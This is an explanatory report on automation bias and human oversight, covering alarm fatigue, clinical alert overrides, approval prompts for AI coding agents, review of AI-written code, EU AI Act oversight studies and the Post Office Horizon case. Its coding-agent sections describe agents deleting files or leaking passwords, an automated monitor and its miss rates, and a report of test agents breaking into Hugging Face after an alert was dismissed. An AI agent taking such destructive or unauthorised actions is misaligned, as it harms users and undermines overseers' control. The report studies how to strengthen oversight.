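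Operators may also switch off an alarm they can't bear. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes how three fishermen drowned off Scotland in 2016 when their boat flooded. The crew had deactivated the boat's flood alarm because it kept waking them for no reason.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. A caseworker complies with the fraud score when she acts because it has warned her. She relies on it when she takes less care because it has given no warning, for example by paying unflagged claims without reading them.

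An assessor needs to ask about both, because an operator may do one well and the other badly. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged claims are fraudulent, about one in 940, so the caseworker has good reason to relax. But if fraudsters learn to avoid the flags, the system will miss more fraud, and nobody will notice because nobody reads the unflagged claims. Overlooking that fraud would be a form of automation bias.

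Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses mainly reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, not just compliance as one might expect. This may be because operators lose all trust in a system that is so visibly wrong.

People are also poor at judging how much weight a warning deserves. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products, first alone and then with one of two alarms, one designed to be better than the students at the task and the other worse. Students with the better alarm followed it too little. They trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves, although it outperformed them. Students with the worse alarm used it when they would have done better to ignore it. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right helped those with the better alarm but did not stop the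 others from using the worse one. The researchers suspect that people treat an alarm as a teammate whose opinion should count for something, even when the person or the alarm alone should decide.

In an earlier laboratory experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to warnings that carried no information. These warnings were particularly hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. A fraud flag printed in red at the top of a claimant's file may therefore influence a caseworker even if they know that most flags are wrong.

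### A refinery, a clinic and a web browser

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms were poorly prioritised, and warnings of the problem that caused the explosion were lost among them.

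Engineers call this an alarm flood. It can happen even if every alarm is accurate, because one fault disturbs the equipment around it and each disturbance sets off its own alarm. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists such tightly coupled equipment among the common causes of nuisance alarms, along with small fluctuations and messages unrelated to safety. The operators at Milford Haven needed fewer alarms and a way to tell which mattered, which better sensitivity would not have given them.

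Doctors get warnings one at a time, when they prescribe a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that doctors overrode 53% of them. The researchers then checked a sample of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 53% of the sample appropriate.

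The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely around the average, depending on the type of alert. For allergy alerts, 92% of overrides were appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For alerts that recommended a different dose or drug because of weak kidneys, only 12% of overrides were appropriate. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides for all types of alert would press doctors about allergies they had already considered, and might still miss the patients with kidney disease.

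Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. Wong and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 82% appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Sicker patients may account for part of the gap, but anyone assessing an alert system should still ask what share of overrides were inappropriate, as well as how often alerts were overridden. The software can count overrides, but experts must review records to judge whether they were appropriate.

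Web browsers offer a more encouraging case. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When Firefox warned that a site would install malicious software, only 7% of users carried on. When the warning was about a site's security certificate, which often means only that the site's owner has made a mistake, 70% of Chrome users and 33% of Firefox users carried on.

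So people do heed some warnings, even ones that interrupt them. Design may explain part of the difference between the browsers. Firefox required more clicks to proceed, and by default it saved a user's decision about a site, so the user saw fewer repeated warnings. The two browsers also had different users. The researchers could not tell how many of the people who proceeded were harmed.

### Approval prompts from AI coding agents

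A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs on a person's computer. One wrong command can delete files or send a password to a stranger, so many agents ask the user to approve commands before running them. The user is then the operator, and the request is a warning, but a weak one because the agent also asks about many harmless commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, but grants that most of the commands were probably safe. The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

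A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it. Anthropic had an outside vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

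Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, because it was introducing an automated check to replace most of the prompts. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had little to lose, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been people who already clicked faster. Professionals protecting their own work would probably do better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

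For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software professionals and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

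However, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they had not expected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, provided that dangerous requests look dangerous. Some users stop the prompts altogether. According to The Decoder, new users of Anthropic's agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

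Dangerous requests often look harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of them with confirmed harm. It counted inadequate user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user what would happen (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt may ask to run a setup script, which programmers do every day, but not show what the script contains. Even a user who read every word of that prompt would approve it.

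These reports show how approval fails but not how often, because nobody files a report when a prompt works. They also suggest that inattentive users do not deserve most of the blame. Zhong and colleagues found a fault in the AI model in 168 reports and a fault in the surrounding software in 218.

### Whether code reviewers stop looking

AI agents often submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program that a person reviews before it is added. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether reviewers become less strict with practice. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all, over about seven months of 2025, and divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

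| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, in which people who have approved many changes without trouble begin to approve by reflex. They think the longer delay reflects a growing queue rather than more care.

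Reviewers may instead have approved more because the code got better, and the study acknowledges that it had no measure of code quality. The makers of all four main agents released updates during the period. If the agents were making fewer mistakes, reviewers were right to approve more.

The researchers give several reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. The typical pull request did not get smaller. In a rough comparison over the same months, approval of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. Each reviewer's approvals were also more closely related to the number of agent changes that person had already seen than to the date.

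None of these findings rules out the possibility that the agents' code improved. A pull request can stay the same size and contain fewer errors, and the comparison with human programmers is what one would expect if only the agents had improved. The last point is stronger, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues put most weight on the comments, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But good code gives reviewers less to comment on. The study shows that people changed how they review AI code. Finding out whether they now miss more errors would require planting errors in pull requests, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, or counting the defects that surface later.

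Professional incident teams also dismiss early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents in a security test, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. According to the article, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, weeks later.

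### Fewer warnings

The most direct remedy is to remove warnings that nobody needs. A Boston hospital changed the default settings of its heart monitors so that they no longer sounded for minor events that nurses routinely ignored (Whalen et al., 2014). Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the hospital found no patients harmed by the change. This suggests that most of those alarms did not protect patients, although the study only compared one hospital before and after the change and could have missed rare harm.

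Anthropic's automated check removes prompts by having a second AI model review each risky command and block the ones that seem dangerous. The user hears about a block only if the agent cannot find another way to proceed. The check blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%.

The check also has a threshold, which trades false alarms against misses. In its earlier account, Anthropic reports that a quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks the commands blocked by the first, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure is imprecise because the set of dangerous commands, drawn from real incidents, had only 52 examples. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, and concedes that this is arguably a step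 backwards for someone who reads every prompt. It still advises people to review risky changes to live systems themselves.

### Tiers and hard stops

Another remedy is to make serious warnings look different from trivial ones. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. The first showed every alert in the same way. The second blocked the order for the most severe interactions, asked for a decision on moderate ones and displayed mild ones without interrupting. Doctors at the second hospital accepted 29% of alerts for moderate interactions, compared with 10% at the first, and 100% of alerts for the most severe, compared with 34%.

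The doctors behind the 100% figure had no way to override the alerts, so it is weaker evidence than the figure for moderate alerts, which doctors in both hospitals could refuse. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if doctors pay more attention once trivial alerts stop interrupting them.

Blocking an action can be dangerous when the warning is wrong. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to get either a near-total block or the usual procedure when they prescribed the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. With the block, 57% of alerts led to the desired response, compared with 14% under the usual procedure. But four patients who needed the combination got their treatment late, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A benefits agency that let its fraud score stop payments automatically would likewise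 delay payments to honest claimants who were flagged by mistake.

### Clearer consequences

Felt and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in the hope, shared by many designers, that people would choose well if it explained the risk. Most people still did not understand the threat, but many more turned back than before. *Improving SSL Warnings* credits the layout, which made the safe choice a bright button and hid the other behind an extra click. This is a good outcome for a browser but would be a poor one for the caseworker, because the agency needs her to judge whether the flag is right. A bright button marked "suspend payment" would only push her towards agreeing with it.

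Explanations may help more with coding agents, because users often don't know which files a command will affect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows them. The agent works on a provisional copy, and at the end the user sees a list of the actual changes and accepts or rejects them. The system interrupts the user only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password. In 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage remained on the list for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

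The experiment shows that the software can hold back damage until someone has looked, but not that a tired user would spot one bad line in a long list. Anthropic's figures give some reason for hope, since users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual commands. Users may reject a plan merely because they want something else, but they are evidently reading it.

Letting users write rules in advance has worked less well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some had an AI model review them, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask me", then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

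### Required reasons

An organisation can also require people to explain their decisions. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this on doctors who prescribed antibiotics for colds and other illnesses that antibiotics do not help. In randomly chosen practices, software prompted doctors for a written justification, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. If a doctor left it blank, the record stated that no justification had been given. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% in these practices. It also fell in practices without the prompt, from 24% to 13%, so the prompt accounts for about seven percentage points of the drop.

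The doctors had to defend their choice where others would see it, and a text box that accepts anything and that nobody reads may achieve much less. Which choice requires a reason also matters. If the agency asks caseworkers to justify every override of the fraud score but lets them confirm a flag with one click, it will get fewer overrides, including correct ones. Requiring a sentence of explanation before stopping anybody's payments would focus the effort where a mistake does the most harm, though with 585 flags a year it would also take the agency some time.

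### Changing what happens by default

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if they leave it unresolved. A test will therefore no longer continue just because someone is too busy or unsure to act. If most alerts are false, however, the pauses will waste a lot of time, and staff will have a reason to mark alerts as resolved without investigating.

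Airports can find out whether that is happening by having their X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into the pictures of real bags, record whether the screener notices, and then tell the screener that it was a test. This measures how many threats screeners catch, and gives them a reason to keep looking because threats appear more often. A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims, some fraudulent and flagged, some honest and flagged, and some fraudulent but not flagged. It would then know how often its caseworkers override a correct flag, confirm a wrong one or overlook a fraud that the system missed.

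## How well do human reviewers catch wrong automated decisions?

The EU's AI Act relies on people such as the benefits agency's caseworkers to catch a system's mistakes, but it does not prescribe a test of how many they catch. Researchers have run such tests with recruiters, bankers, pathologists, army cadets and paid volunteers. The reviewers often accepted wrong outputs, and they also rejected correct ones. The staff of an American child-welfare hotline did better, probably because they could look things up.

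### What Article 14 expects of overseers

Article 14 of the Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

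Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but a caseworker who knows about it can still confirm a wrong flag at the end of a long day. Most of the article also concerns design, so a provider can do much of what it requires by supplying clear instructions and an override button, whether or not reviewers use the button when they should.

It can also be unclear what the overseer should treat as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that overseers can check accuracy against the level the provider says to expect, but Article 14 also makes them responsible for fundamental rights. For example, a provider may consider its hiring tool fair because it selects equally qualified men and women at the same rate, while the employer's overseer thinks the qualifications themselves favour men. The Act does not make clear whether she is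 bound by the provider's idea of fairness. It is hard to prove that automation bias led her to the wrong decision if nobody knows the right one, and the analysis concludes that a court would have to rely on expert testimony for now.

### Two opposite mistakes

A caseworker who follows a wrong flag makes what psychologists call an error of commission, and one who misses a fraud because no flag appeared makes an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias, which means relying too much on an automated system. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed them.

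A study has to measure both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because a reviewer can eliminate one of them by always accepting or always overriding the system's output. In the example with 10,000 claims, the fraud score flagged 495 honest claimants and 90 fraudulent ones. A caseworker who overrode all 585 flags would never follow a wrong flag, but she would pay every fraudulent claimant.

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, k the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and r the share of right outputs that she overturns. Her work reduces the total number of errors only if

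e × k > (1 − e) × r.

If a reviewer checks about 496 wrong flags and 90 right ones, and clears half of the wrong flags and a third of the right ones, she corrects about 248 errors and introduces 30. Her review is useful to the agency. But if she reviewed 1,000 decisions by a system that is wrong only 2% of the time, at the same rates she would correct 10 errors and introduce about 327. Reporting only that she caught half of the errors would make her look equally useful in both jobs.

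The inequality weights all errors equally, but they are rarely equally bad. An agency might accept several missed frauds to spare one honest family, and would then want caseworkers to override more freely.

### Following wrong advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair.

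The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still affected by their personal prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

This is probably the most worrying result for Article 14, since these are the kinds of people who will oversee AI systems. But discrimination may be unusually hard to catch one case at a time. A recruiter can see that the system preferred a particular man to a particular woman, but there may be a good reason for that. She would have to compare selection rates across hundreds of applicants, as New York's bias auditors do, to find out that the system generally marks women down. In this experiment, choosing a better system improved fairness more than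 having a human overseer did.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each participant checked ten figures against the tables, so every error was visible. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were right or wrong, whether participants had to correct the figures they rejected, and whether they could earn a bonus for good work.

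Participants who had to correct the figures they rejected rejected fewer and accepted more wrong ones. Agreeing was the quickest way to finish. The bonus had no consistent effect, so a lack of financial incentive does not fully explain the problem.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including demographic factors such as age. A week before the task, participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a survey that seemed unrelated. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Whether an agency would benefit from hiring sceptics depends on how often its system is wrong. If the system almost never errs, sceptics have few mistakes to catch and many chances to overturn a right answer.

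### Cadets, the public and rejected advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tried to measure both mistakes. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were about the same age and had also attended university. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

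The main results come from the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice for themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training and lessons about AI explain this, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in how often the groups followed wrong advice remained after the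 researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the groups differed in more than their training.

The finding that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is based on the third row of the table, which probably exaggerates aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted every easy trial with AI advice. If so, a participant whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's advice would also count as having rejected that advice.

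A rough correction is possible for the cadets. They had 516 such trials, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them. They kept their first answer in 229 of those 258. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they were already right in about 199 of the 229. That leaves about 30 rejections of correct advice out of 59 opportunities. Likewise, they had about 199 chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and did so 20 times. Cadets still seem to have rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice, though the estimate would change a lot if they were more accurate in the main task than during practice.

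Cadets switched in 6.5% of cases when an AI advised them and 6.1% when a human analyst did, so it may also be misleading to call their reluctance to switch an aversion to algorithms.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, and in real life a system's test record is a good reason to trust it. But in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the result also shows how easily a vendor could win the cadets' trust by overstating how much a system had been tested.

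Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

### How advice changes an expert's answer

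Reviewers often shift their judgement partway towards the system's answer, which can also produce a wrong decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 28 pathology professionals, over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second time limit.

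One can measure how far a person moves towards advice with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight in this study, on a slightly adjusted version of the measure, was 0.51. That is a reasonable weight for a second opinion, and the pathologists' estimates were more accurate with the AI than without it.

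But laboratories often need to know whether a sample is above or below a cut-off. The study used 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist in the example was correctly below the cut-off until her compromise with the AI put her above it. In the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants moved to the AI's side of the cut-off 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38. So although the AI improved their estimates on average, these switches introduced more errors than they corrected.

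Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often pathologists followed wrong advice when they received it. However, pathologists sometimes judge the same image differently two weeks later, and no group did the second round unaided, so in some of the 38 cases the pathologist might have changed their mind anyway.

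Participants made 19 of these errors both with and without the countdown, but time pressure made the errors larger. They averaged 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it. Participants also gave the AI's advice more weight when they were rushed, while more experienced professionals gave it less weight than less experienced ones did.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects of AI help that would not show up in the number of correct answers. Their 290 British participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation. Two other groups got a recommendation and either an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives.

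Signal detection theory can also measure how much evidence a person demands before answering yes. The researchers calculated this quantity, called the criterion, alongside sensitivity (d′):

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

A c of zero means no leaning either way, and a positive c means the person needs a lot of convincing. The starting value was about 1.16, which indicates strong caution. A bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect on c. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups.

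A lower c could matter a great deal when a caseworker is deciding whether claimants have committed fraud. If a caseworker with a d′ of 1.5 saw her c fall from 1.16 to 0.82, she would identify 47% of fraudsters instead of 34%, but she would also wrongly accuse about 6% of honest claimants instead of 3%. If she judged about four and a half honest claimants for every fraudster, her overall accuracy would stay the same, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would not notice that she was wrongly accusing twice as many people.

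Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which seems too strong a term for what happened in the puzzles. People who start out very reluctant to say yes may be right to become less reluctant, and whether the shift is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. The claim that experts are just as susceptible also goes beyond the evidence, because the participants were lay people. Those who knew more about this kind of task did better but shifted no less, and they may not behave as a pathologist or a fraud investigator would.

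### Call screeners with faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a risk model has helped them by scoring each case from 1 to 20, based on the family's history with public services. If the model estimates a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

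Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for parts of some families' records, so staff had seen scores that differed from those the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how people respond to mistaken scores at work. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made.

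Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the system, so they were not simply ignoring it. If the county had acted on the scores automatically, nobody would have been able to correct the wrong ones.

The screeners could make good decisions without knowing about the fault because they had heard the caller and could open the family's records, which still showed the correct history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, gives access to these records as one reason staff could make better decisions. A screener who read that a family had several earlier investigations would worry about the child whatever the score.

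The wrong scores in the study were not randomly assigned, and most were close to the right ones, so the study provides little evidence of how staff would handle a wildly wrong score. The comparison also treats the corrected score as the right answer, although the model can be wrong about a family. Staff overrode many of the mistaken recommendations, but not all of them.

People catch some kinds of mistakes at work better than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

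The hotline result does fit a broader pattern. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments on AI advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter involved experts doing tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used either online workers with no stake in the task or experts doing something unrelated to their jobs. Where real experts did real tasks, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker. (The review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

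Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in these experiments had no reason to try. That is plausible for people paid a small sum to predict whether a stranger will reoffend. It is less convincing for the Joint Research Centre's participants, who were professionals making decisions in their own line of work, and for the pathologists, who were doing a routine task.

### Green's case against oversight rules

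Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that laws such as Article 14 may do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and finds that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies therefore give faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. Legislators who believe that a reviewer will catch the mistakes will allow agencies to use algorithms that they would otherwise have rejected, and the reviewer is easy to blame when something goes wrong.

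For example, more than eight in ten of the fraud score's flags are false alarms. A council that would never let such software stop people's benefits on its own might approve it after hearing that a caseworker makes the final decision, even though nobody has to show that the caseworker notices the false alarms.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

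Defenders of oversight can reply that Allegheny County's screeners caught mistakes and that families would have been worse off without the screeners. Reviewers help when they have information that the system lacks. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either.

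This is a good argument for keeping reviewers, but it does not really answer Green. He could accept everything about the hotline and still ask why a legislature should assume that a busy benefits office works the same way. The county's evidence is about its own staff, with their own access to records, and is the kind of evidence he wants every agency to produce. Article 14 would be stronger if it required such evidence. Under Green's approach, however, agencies might run one favourable test before launch and never repeat it.

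Human reviewers may add less as automated systems improve. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either did alone. The original researchers thought participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. The reanalysis found signs that participants used a simpler strategy, giving their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise deferring to the model. On factual questions, those who talked with the model for longer did worse. A reviewer who uses this strategy adds less as new models learn things that she knew and earlier models did not.

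### Why the results differ

Whether reviewers had extra information best explains how well they caught errors. The hotline staff had the caller's account and the correct records. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no obvious way to see that the system's advice was discriminatory. The information also has to be independent of the system and relevant to its mistake, because reading more can make reviewers more confident without helping them find the error. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

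Having the right information does not fully explain whether reviewers catch errors. Beck and colleagues' participants all had the table with the right figure in front of them, but many still accepted a wrong one when correcting it took more work. Effort seems to determine whether people use the information they have. However, extra work that deters an online worker may not deter a professional who fears for a child, since hotline staff overrode wrong scores even though they had to ask a supervisor. Other workplaces may punish people for overriding, which would deter them more than a few extra clicks.

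The evidence on time is weaker. The countdown made pathologists rely more on the AI, but it did not make them overturn more right answers. Ten seconds per image is also unlike a real backlog, in which people have been approving similar cases for weeks and may have stopped reading them closely. Green thinks time is a serious problem in practice. A University of Michigan news item, *Green* (Hindi, 2025), quotes him as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

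Feedback explains the least so far. Benk and Miller told participants during training whether they had been right, and everyone got better at the puzzles, but those who received recommendations still lowered their standard of evidence. The cadets and the public both got feedback in practice, so feedback cannot account for the difference between them. Feedback may matter more where mistakes are rare. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had stopped expecting it to fail. Planting known errors among real cases, as airports do, would remind reviewers that the system can fail.

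The order in which people see the evidence and the AI's advice probably matters too. The cadets had to answer before any advice appeared, which may be one reason so few gave up a right answer. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and can decide more accurately if they form their own view beforehand. A benefits agency could hide the fraud score until the caseworker has read the file and written down her own view. This would take longer. Benk and Miller's participants averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when the AI simply gave them one.

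## What happens to operators who dispute an automated system?

A caseworker who notices that a fraud flag is wrong still needs the power to set it aside, or someone with that power who will listen to her. Most experiments on oversight give participants this power, since they can reject an answer with a click and move on. At work, an operator who rejects an output may need a manager's approval or miss a target, and in the worst case she is personally penalised for disagreeing.

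### Shortfalls that did not exist

This happened to hundreds of people who ran British post offices. In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, a conventional accounting system from Fujitsu that did not use AI. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in successive versions created "illusory" gains and losses, and that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this.

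Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches. They operated Horizon and came under suspicion when its figures were wrong. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted her cash and entered the total. If the total was below Horizon's figure, she could not start the next period until she had paid the difference or accepted it as a debt. The screen had no option for disputing the difference.

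A sub-postmaster's contract made her liable for losses she caused through carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated shortfalls as such losses unless she could show otherwise. She could call a helpline, but many sub-postmasters later testified that its staff told them nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, has said that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled when she followed the helpline's instructions.

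A sub-postmaster who could not pay had to either stop trading or commit the crime of false accounting by signing accounts that declared cash she did not have. Hamilton signed the accounts. The Post Office charged her with theft, then dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, openly disputed shortfalls of about £25,000. He called the helpline 91 times, and the Post Office sued him for the money. He had no lawyer and could not identify a fault in Horizon, and in 2007 a judge concluded that the system had been working properly. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

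Castleton had little chance of identifying a fault because Fujitsu held the full transaction logs and its own list of known errors, while sub-postmasters could see only limited reports of their branch's recent business. Some Fujitsu engineers could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

### The presumption that the computer was right

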